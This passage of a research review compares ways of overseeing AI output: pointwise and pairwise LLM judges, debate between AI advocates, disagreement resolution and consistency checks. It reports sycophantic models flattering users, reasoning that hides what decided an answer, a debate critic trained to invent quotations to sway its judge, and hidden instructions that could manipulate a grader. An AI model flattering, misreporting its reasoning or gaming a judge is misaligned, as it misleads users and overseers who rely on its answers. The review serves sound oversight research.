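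Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test with answers of varying quality, which helps to separate the two explanations. They paired an answer that obeyed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Both methods identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. When they made only the faulty answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell steeply, most of all when that answer broke only one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy barely changed.

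Pointwise scores were therefore fine-grained enough to reflect one broken rule out of three. The result also supports the stronger claim against comparison, because tone outweighed a real fault rather than just breaking a tie. But a broken formatting rule is a fairly large fault and easy to check, so the test doesn't show that pointwise grading would catch a subtler one.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence against the coarseness explanation. It uses 319 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. In one pair, the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other gives an impressive list of applications in medicine, finance and transport. The paper also uses 358 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers. For both sets, each pointwise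 score is an average of all the points on the scale, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. This yields decimals, so rounding can't hide a small preference.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, pointwise | Deceptive pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, pointwise | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
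| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

Pointwise grading did better than pairwise grading on the deceptive pairs and worse on the ordinary ones. If it were only a coarser version of pairwise grading, it would have done worse on both. When comparing answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 36% of the deceptive pairs right, well below the 50% it would get by guessing, so the attractive answers misled it. When grading each answer alone, it got 52%, only slightly better than guessing. It had stopped preferring the wrong answer but mostly still couldn't tell which was better.

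Jeong and colleagues also asked a judge that compared answers to explain its choices, and read 100 explanations of wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose but gave it too little weight.

For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, the gap on deceptive pairs shrank to two percentage points, or about six of the 319 pairs. GPT-4o is more than two years old, so current judges may show no gap at all. But Tripathi and colleagues found no improvement from small to large judges, which is a reason for doubt.

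Coarse scores are still part of the explanation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, its pointwise scores tied 59.8% of the time, against 3.9% when it compared the answers directly. The reference scores favoured one answer in nearly nine out of ten of the tied pairs. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time. That figure was 66% when the reference scores were close and 94% when they were far apart, so the reference scores differed widely in many of the tied pairs.

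Much of this lost information can be recovered without comparing answers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score in 17% of pairs. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, picked the better answer in 72% of those ties. Widening the scale from 1–9 to 1–99 didn't reduce ties in the most likely score, which fits GPT-5's tendency to reuse a few numbers.

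Pointwise grading thus seems to resist distractors for both reasons. It protects weaker judges from deceptive answers even without rounding, but some of its apparent steadiness comes from scores that would have stayed the same no matter what changed. Rounding probably also contributes to the tie rates that Tripathi and colleagues report. They too averaged scores over probabilities, and two such averages rarely match exactly, so they presumably rounded the scores before counting ties.

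### Winners among near-equal answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, a June 2026 study by Abel Yagubyan, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges on 29 pairs of good answers. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. GPT-4o-mini picked winners between answers it had scored almost equally. GPT-4.1-mini's scores were also close, with an average gap of 0.36 points out of 10 between paired answers. Both judges could answer "tie", but that was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on only three pairs and GPT-4o-mini's on none.

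On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. This flip rate varied widely. About three times in ten, a judge gave the same verdict on a pair in all 50 runs, but on another 28% of pairs the flip rate was above 20%. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, came up in 44% of runs.

Yagubyan concludes that comparison creates differences where there are none. That may be right for the pairs with unstable verdicts. But the scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. Random variation between runs also made up 45% of the variance in scores, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Where a judge chose the same answer 50 times out of 50, the repetition can't show whether it detected a real difference that the scores missed or consistently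 favored an irrelevant trait.

### Order, circular preferences and language

Comparison also creates errors that can't arise when a judge sees one answer at a time. The best known is order bias. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an evaluation that doesn't balance the order of the answers has a bias 1.23 times as large as the typical difference it is meant to measure.

A judge can also have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, which leaves no best answer. A fixed scale rules out such cycles, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C.

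Even a careful overseer can end up with circular preferences. Suppose reply A is the most complete, followed by B and then C. B is the clearest, followed by C and then A. C is the friendliest, followed by A and then B. If she always picks the reply that wins on two of the three traits, she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This is another form of Sunstein's worry, since each comparison depends on whichever traits happen to distinguish that pair.

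Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 judges and found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of cases for the smaller judge and 7.6% for the larger. When the judges ranked three answers at a time, replacing one answer reversed the ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and the order of the answers.

Some circles are noise. If a judge tossed a coin for each of three comparisons, two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25%, would be circular. Such noise should be most common where the answers are about equally good, and there it does little harm. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the correct ranking. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a judge as inconsistent for tying A with B and B with C but not A with C. That can be reasonable, since two differences too small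 to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

Rewording the prompt doesn't seem to help much. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates to reduce circular preferences, with limited improvement.

Language is a particularly clean distractor because translating a correct answer into Swahili doesn't make it wrong. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges multiple-choice questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which means they favoured English answers. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favoured English answers, while others favoured answers in the question's language.

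Judges may favour English because they prefer predictable text and most models are trained on far more English than any other language. But Zhou and colleagues found only a modest correlation between predictability and preference, and judges still leaned towards English when two answers were equally predictable. Earlier studies found that judges also mark down answers in less common languages when grading each answer alone, so that method doesn't cure the bias. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test whether comparison makes the bias worse.

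### What pointwise scores miss

Defenders of comparison reply that pointwise scores also have serious faults. One is that LLM judges give nearly everything a high mark. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, in a setting close to the antibiotic example. People in India wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and three language models answered them. Native speakers and two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, then rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

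The LLM judges' scores clustered near the maximum, while people's scores varied about four times as much relative to their average. People marked answers down for missing information and subtle factual errors that the LLM judges tended to overlook. On individual answers, the LLM judges' scores correlated at only about 0.13 with people's scores and about 0.40 with each other. Yet the average scores put the three models in broadly the same order whoever did the rating. Hamna and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are useful for ranking models and sorting large numbers of answers, but can't replace people in judging how good an answer is.

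That result is worrying for anyone who wants a judge to approve single answers, but it doesn't clearly favor comparison. The same raters also compared the answers in pairs. They all ranked Llama last, but GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's answers overall, while people preferred Qwen3's. The human raters weren't medical experts and said accuracy was hard to assess, so the LLM judges may have been less wrong about accuracy than the correlations suggest. The three-option scale also made scores more likely to bunch together.

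A related weakness is that pointwise scores can reflect the question more than the answer. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers in Landesberg's main dataset, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. GPT-5 was better at recognising which questions had weak answers than at telling which answer to a given question was best. Such scores are a poor way to choose between answers to the same question, but they could still help an overseer decide which replies need a closer look.

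Pointwise scores also reflect differences in severity between raters, which comparison cancels out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates how reliably LLM judges could score systems with unlimited test questions. With a generic pointwise scoring guide, reliability could reach at most 0.62 out of 1. A better prompt raised that limit to 0.80, and pairwise grading in both orders raised it to 0.99 with a single judge. As with the essay markers, these figures measure agreement, not accuracy.

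Pointwise grading may also be more vulnerable to text written to manipulate the judge, such as a hidden instruction to award full marks, because the judge has no normal answer beside it to make the trick stand out. Jeong and colleagues' deceptive answers don't test this, because they were meant to look good and not to take control of the judge.

### Making comparison safer

Most proposed remedies keep the second answer but change how the judge uses it. The simplest is to show the judge each pair in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that, if the verdict changes with the order, the pair be called a tie or sent to a person.

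That rule discards some information. A judge may strongly favour A in one order and only slightly favour B in the other, which is still evidence for A. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small judge that often changed its verdict when the order changed. Combining the two final verdicts gave 57% accuracy, with ties counted as half right. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner raised accuracy to 73%, but gave slightly worse results on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. Averaging is better for an overseer who must choose, but a changed verdict is still a useful warning that the choice is uncertain.

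Repeating the comparison reduces random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the verdict from all 50 about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a single run. Removing randomness from the judge's word choice also cut the average flip rate, to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither step would stop a judge from consistently preferring a confident tone.

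A tie option can stop judges from picking a winner between equally good answers only if they use it, and the judges tested by Tripathi and colleagues rarely did. Wang and colleagues found that adding a tie option lowered Llama's accuracy from 74% to 73% on one dataset and from 80% to 78% on another. Every pair in those tests had a preferred answer, so a tie could never be fully right, and the results are little evidence of how a tie option affects judgments of pairs that really are equal.

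A tie also doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad, as when two replies omit simvastatin. None of these experiments let judges call both answers unacceptable. That option would probably help people who can spot the omission, but it requires an absolute judgement of each answer, and LLM judges that give nearly everything top marks may seldom use it.

The remedy with the best evidence is to assess each answer separately before comparing them. In Jeong and colleagues' version, the judge writes a critique of each answer without seeing the other, then reads both critiques and chooses. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%. GPT-4 gained three points and GPT-4o almost nothing. On MT-Bench, accuracy changed by about three points at most, and it fell for two of the four judges.

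Hiding the other answer from the judge seems to matter. When the judge wrote a separate critique of each answer while seeing both, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 38% on the deceptive pairs and GPT-4o-mini 69%. Wang and colleagues tested a hybrid in which the judge scores both answers in one prompt, with mixed results. It raised Llama's best accuracy on one dataset from 74% to 77%, but Llama reached 79% by grading each answer alone. GPT-4o did best by choosing between the two answers, at 90%, compared with 88% for either kind of scoring.

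## The case for debate: an alternative with an advocate

Overseers can notice a flaw and still give it too little weight, as the LLM judge in Jeong and colleagues' study often did. Supporters of debate think such an overseer needs an opposing debater to point out the flaw and explain why it matters. If she only reads a second reply that mentions simvastatin, she has to spot that sentence among all the other differences. An advocate for the second reply would tell her that the first leaves out a dangerous interaction, which she could then look up.

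### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns arguing before a person, who then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. People can recognise a good result in some tasks they can't do themselves, such as making a robot do a backflip, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to find. A person may still recognise such a flaw once one system points it out, and if that objection is misleading, the other system can point that out too. The paper's central claim is that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

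In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She can follow both points, though she might not have thought of them herself. The debate should end when one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind, which may be well after she first feels sure.

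They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. Suppose the judge is a fast program, H, that says yes or no. The questions it can settle depend on who helps it:

- alone: H(q)
- with one AI supplying an argument x: ∃x H(q, x)
- with a second AI supplying a reply y: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The last line means that the first AI wins only if it has an argument that holds up against every possible reply. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. With enough turns, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems solvable with a manageable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

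For example, suppose an AI states how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. The AI must also split that total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The AI then splits the count for that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge checks it.

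The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes mistakes, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. Medical advice also doesn't divide as neatly as a range of numbers. Their one experiment used a small image classifier as the judge, which identified handwritten digits from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. They then had two programs that could see the whole image choose the pixels. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, but the test favoured it because neither program could lie about a pixel.

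### One puzzle with and without an opponent

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes several sets of arguments about the same number puzzle. The task is to choose, from five values, the correct intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose 6 when it worked alone.

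GPT-4o's case for 6, read by itself, is an example of consultancy. GPT-4o multiplied 3 by 7 to get 21, added 3 to reach 24, and called 3 + 3 = 6 a crucial step. A judge who read only this would have to notice for herself that the calculation leaves out a 7 and never uses the 6. GPT-4o didn't repair the argument in later rounds, and ended by comparing the 6 to seasoning in a recipe.

In the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 defended 3/7 against GPT-4o. It gave the full solution, then pointed out that GPT-4o had never reached 24 with all four numbers. Later it added that 3 × 7 + 3 uses only three of them. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, repeated this objection in its reasoning and chose 3/7. Even a judge who is bad at puzzles can check this objection by counting the numbers used.

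Jiang and colleagues also tried double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither AI responds to the other. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, again chose 3/7, but it called the matter debatable and mentioned errors in the case for 6 without specifying them. Reading both cases was enough for the judge to reach the right verdict here, but it identified the mistake only in the debate.

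### What a comparison with consultancy measures

In many debate experiments, the judge chooses between the same two answers in every condition. In consultancy, she hears an argument for only one of them, but she knows what the other is. If she does better with debate, the improvement comes from the opposing argument, not from seeing an alternative answer. Measuring the effect of seeing an alternative would require comparing judges who see one answer with judges who see two, which none of the experiments below does.

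The usual form of consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate. Researchers often assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. A judge who believed everything she heard would then score 50%, however much the consultant knew. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy look artificially bad. A real chatbot argues for the answer it has chosen, which usually has a better than even chance of being right.

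### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments mostly used questions about long passages of text. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions of this kind. The judges didn't have full access to the passage.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the human judges couldn't see, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the passage from the judges but used language models as debaters. Debate helped both human judges and weaker LLM judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

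Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy there, and it didn't reliably beat giving the judge only the question and the candidate answers.

Michael, Khan and Kenton used a form of consultancy in which the judge hears one AI argue and then selects an answer, so she needs to know the options. Their comparisons with debate therefore test the effect of adding an opposing argument. A debater who can quote a passage hidden from the judge also gives her new evidence, and Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the early gains came from this rather than from better checking. Those gains can still be relevant to oversight, because a lay rater who has never heard of the simvastatin interaction also lacks a fact that an advocate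 could supply, though she would need a source she trusts to confirm it.

### Debate and people's mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent experiment with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed 507 human judgements about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and hid no text from the judges. The main comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who talked to a consultant.

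Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues used this answer to divide people into those with true and false beliefs. Where the groups were too uneven, they randomly removed some responses from the larger one. Each person then chose between two specific statements. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s: either the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, or it funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. (The first is true.)

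Each participant then got either a debate or a consultancy. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements, in three rounds of up to 100 words. In the consultancy, a single copy defended one of the statements and answered the person's questions. Everyone then chose again between the same two statements, so people in both conditions saw both answers before and after the exchange.

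| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 | 7 |
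| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate was statistically significant (p = .028), and consultancy produced no gain. As the last two columns show, consultancy and debate corrected similar shares of people, about one in five, but consultants also talked 18 people out of a right answer, compared with 4 in debate. The opposing argument seems to have worked mainly by keeping people who were already right from switching to a wrong answer.

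Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. More confident people were still more likely to be right after a debate. Of everyone who read a debate and then chose again between the same two statements, including those who went on to discuss it, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75.

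These results are encouraging but not decisive. The final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, differ by about nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. The changes in accuracy differ by more, but the people who read debates started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues assigned each consultant its statement, so consultancy had the handicap described above. They also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

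In a further test, 89 people answered a question about a technology, read a debate on that question, and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The increase is in the same direction as the earlier result but isn't statistically significant, so it's uncertain whether reading a debate on one question helps people answer another.

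Debate had mixed effects on LLM judges. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Three other commercial models hardly changed. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance. Claude Sonnet 4, the only LLM judge tested with both debate and consultancy, did no better with debate.

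Carro and colleagues suggest that the commercial models could already answer most of the questions, so the arguments could add little. That can explain small gains but not Gemma's collapse. They think Gemma and the other small models were too weak to evaluate the arguments, which would mean that debate needs a judge of some minimum ability.

### Resolving the disagreement first

Jiang and colleagues propose that the two AIs try to agree before the judge decides. In their procedure, called disagreement resolution, each AI reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says which of them has the stronger argument on each. It can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The aim is to find the crux, a premise or step on which the whole dispute depends. The AIs stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge then confirms or overrides the shared answer, or settles any remaining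 dispute.

For the antibiotic question, the two AIs might agree on the dose and side effects and disagree only about whether it is safe to take clarithromycin with simvastatin. An overseer could settle that by checking the regulator's advice.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions, with weak LLM judges and no people. They kept only questions on which two stronger models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 57.0% with double consultancy and 49.2% with debate. They saw both AIs' answers in all three conditions, so the differences come from how the AIs argued. (The judges scored 19.6% alone, but they then had to choose from all the options, on questions selected because a strong model had got them wrong.)

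Debate did surprisingly poorly. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge picking at random would have scored 50%. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both small and old by now. They were less accurate on average when the advocates answered each other than when the advocates made separate cases. With stronger judges, disagreement resolution lost its advantage and did slightly worse than debate.

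The result for disagreement resolution is weak evidence about whether judges can check a crux, because they rarely had to. The AIs agreed in 607 cases and disagreed in only 12, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times. The score therefore mostly measures how often two strong models persuade each other of the right answer. Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than the procedure.

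The exchange did help, though. Jiang and colleagues resampled the questions so that each model in a pair was initially right about half the time, so trusting one model would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% across the twelve combinations of models and questions, while debate averaged about 42%. But on the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on wrong answers more often than right ones, and disagreement resolution scored only about 35%.

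Even successful exchanges can include reversals. In the number puzzle, each AI first adopted the other's answer, then both switched back, and GPT-4o accepted 3/7 for good only on the third turn. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are honest and reason reliably. If both make the same error or have a reason to hide one, then once they agree, there is no opponent who might expose it.

### Persuasive falsehoods

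Critics of debate object that judges may reward the better speaker instead of the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 369 people. Each person read an AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating early information to anchor the reader, using fallacies, using jargon or being long-winded.

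The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Everyone saw a debate with both suspects in it, so the experiment shows that presentation matters within debate, but it doesn't show whether debate is better or worse than consultancy. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six LLM judges, so the effect is probably larger than a typical trick would have.

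Only 30% of people noticed which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Accuracy was 63% when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of that gap may come from differences between the stories.

Defenders can reply that honest debaters can use these tricks too. If both sides use them equally well, their effects may largely cancel out. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which suggests that skilled advocacy helps truth more than falsehood, at least when debaters can quote a text. But even if truth has the advantage on average, a judge can still be misled. When developers train models through debate, for instance, a critic may learn to invent quotations that sway the judge, as happened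 in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to objections. Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Careful readers may be more likely to look at physical evidence, so it isn't clear that a checklist would produce the same improvement.

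### Judges who have already made up their minds

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. If a false answer matches what the judge already thinks, the honest debater may have to rely on premises the judge rejects. Carro and colleagues' results partly address this worry. Debate raised accuracy among people with a false general belief from 20.0% to 44.4%, but most of them were still wrong afterwards. This was the largest change in the table, although it wasn't significant on its own.

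Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. Carro and colleagues tried this by sorting the answers of people who had read the same debate into groups of three and taking each group's majority answer. These majority answers were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose by about five points.

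Votes help less when judges make the same mistakes. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three. Carro and colleagues had told most of the copies on some panels to hold the same false belief, and debate tended to push each copy further towards whichever belief it had been given. This result may exaggerate how stubborn LLM judges are, since their instructions were to answer from an assigned perspective, though also to revise it if they met strong reasons.

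### When the critic knows no more than the judge

An advocate can't point out a flaw that it hasn't found. Elasky and colleagues tested how much this matters using LLM judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In consultancy, the AI that wrote the answer defended it, and in debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Unlike in the other experiments, the judges saw only one proposed answer, so any benefit came from the criticism.

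Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. It added 7 to 16 points to a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

The three successful critics were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than their judges were when reading the answer alone, while the two unsuccessful critics were no better. The judges in the successful pairings also nearly always checked the critic's claims by working through the problem. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked the answer in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. It had started to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. Five pairings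 are too few to tell whether the critic's ability or the judge's diligence mattered more.

Supporters of debate can accept this limit, since they mainly want to use debate when the AI knows more than its overseer. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work showing that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. It isn't yet clear which effect will be larger. A critic that shares the model's blind spot about simvastatin won't raise the interaction, however well it argues.

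Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts. For approving a single answer, they suggest a shorter procedure in which one AI answers, another criticises the answer once and the judge checks the criticism. An overseer using this procedure wouldn't need to see a second answer.

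## The case for consistency checks: faults that only a second output reveals

A consistency check uses the second output as evidence about the first, not as a competing answer. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the check can work even when no critic knows more than the overseer.

Supporters of this view point out that some faults consist of a difference between outputs. A model flatters a user if it would have told her something different had she held a different opinion. It is politically biased if it treats two requests unequally when they differ only in political side, and a loan decision depends on religion if changing the applicant's religion would change the decision. An overseer can read one output closely and still miss these faults.

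### Flattery with two prompts

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives an example. A woman ate the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning, and then teased him about it. The prompt asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and ends with the user's opinion that it wasn't. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answers no. It answers yes when that opinion is removed from the prompt.

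Neither answer looks suspicious alone, since reasonable people could give either. In its written reasoning, the model notes the user's opinion but justifies its answer by calling the offence minor. Only the second run shows that the opinion decided the answer.

A model that agrees with a user may be flattering them, or it may favor that view whatever the user says. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B, a small model, agreed 90% of the time with users who said books are better than films. It disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse, so it had a stable preference for books. On 7 of 25 topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, it agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average. A test that presented only one side could not have distinguished these two patterns.

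In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four current chatbots 1,000 family and personal conflicts, each told from both sides. In one version, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. Klem and Peters counted a chatbot as flattering if it told both people that they weren't at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of conflicts through the interface that programmers use and in 43% through its public website, so overseers need to test the version that people talk to.

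This check is weaker than the one with the doughnut because the two accounts stress different facts, and someone could sincerely think that neither the mother nor the teenager did anything wrong.

### Rules that related outputs must obey

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had already set out the general form of such a test:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

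Here f is the model and the x's are requests. P is a relation between the requests, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy when P holds. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong.

Consistency checks have found contradictory outputs in several areas. The probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but on 10.9% of questions the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, it refused 78 who would have received bail if their criminal records had been worse.

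The chess results matter most for oversight. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, so people can't easily judge its assessment of a position. But they know that rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. Such large errors were rare, but a beginner could recognise them.

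Political bias needs a looser rule, because a defence of one party's health policy can't match a defence of the other's word for word. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair taking opposing political perspectives. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the depth, engagement and evidence in the two replies. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The judge also looked for refusals and for acknowledgement of opposing views.

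| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Sonnet 4.5 was therefore grading both itself and competing models. Anthropic compared Sonnet's verdicts with those of two other LLM judges, which agreed with Sonnet on 92% and 94% of pairs. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But LLM judges can agree and still overlook the same faults. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but didn't engage with the request.

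Equal treatment can also be the wrong standard. If the evidence for one position is much stronger, an honest model should write a better-supported case for it, and the check would count that against the model.

### The most that one output can show

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well an overseer could possibly do with a single output. She reads one output, which is equally likely to come from a sound system or a faulty one, and has to accept or reject it. Her balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often she accepts the sound system's outputs and how often she rejects the faulty system's. The highest she can reach is:

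best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two systems' outputs differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible outputs, in how often the two systems produce an output from the set. It is 0 if each output is as likely from one system as from the other, and 1 if the systems have no outputs in common.

To prove this, let A be the set of outputs the overseer accepts. The sound system produces an output in A with probability P₀(A), and the faulty system does so with probability P₁(A). Her balanced accuracy is then ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], which equals ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. The difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) can't exceed TV, whichever outputs she accepts.

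Xu's main example is an AI service that holds data on many customers. When a customer asks for his delivery address, a faulty system may give him another customer's data.

- When TV is 0, the wrong address looks just like a right one. The overseer can't beat 50%, however clever she is.
- When TV is 0.5, half of the leaks are obviously the wrong kind of thing, such as a blood type where the address should be. She can reject those and accept everything else. She then catches 50% of leaks with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 75%.
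- When TV is 1, every leak is obviously the wrong kind of thing, and she can reach 100%.

The bound is related to d'. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal spread, TV is 2Φ(d'/2) − 1, and the best balanced accuracy is Φ(d'/2), the formula for judging single items. But d' usually describes what a particular overseer perceives, so training or better tools might raise it. They can't change TV, because it describes the outputs themselves.

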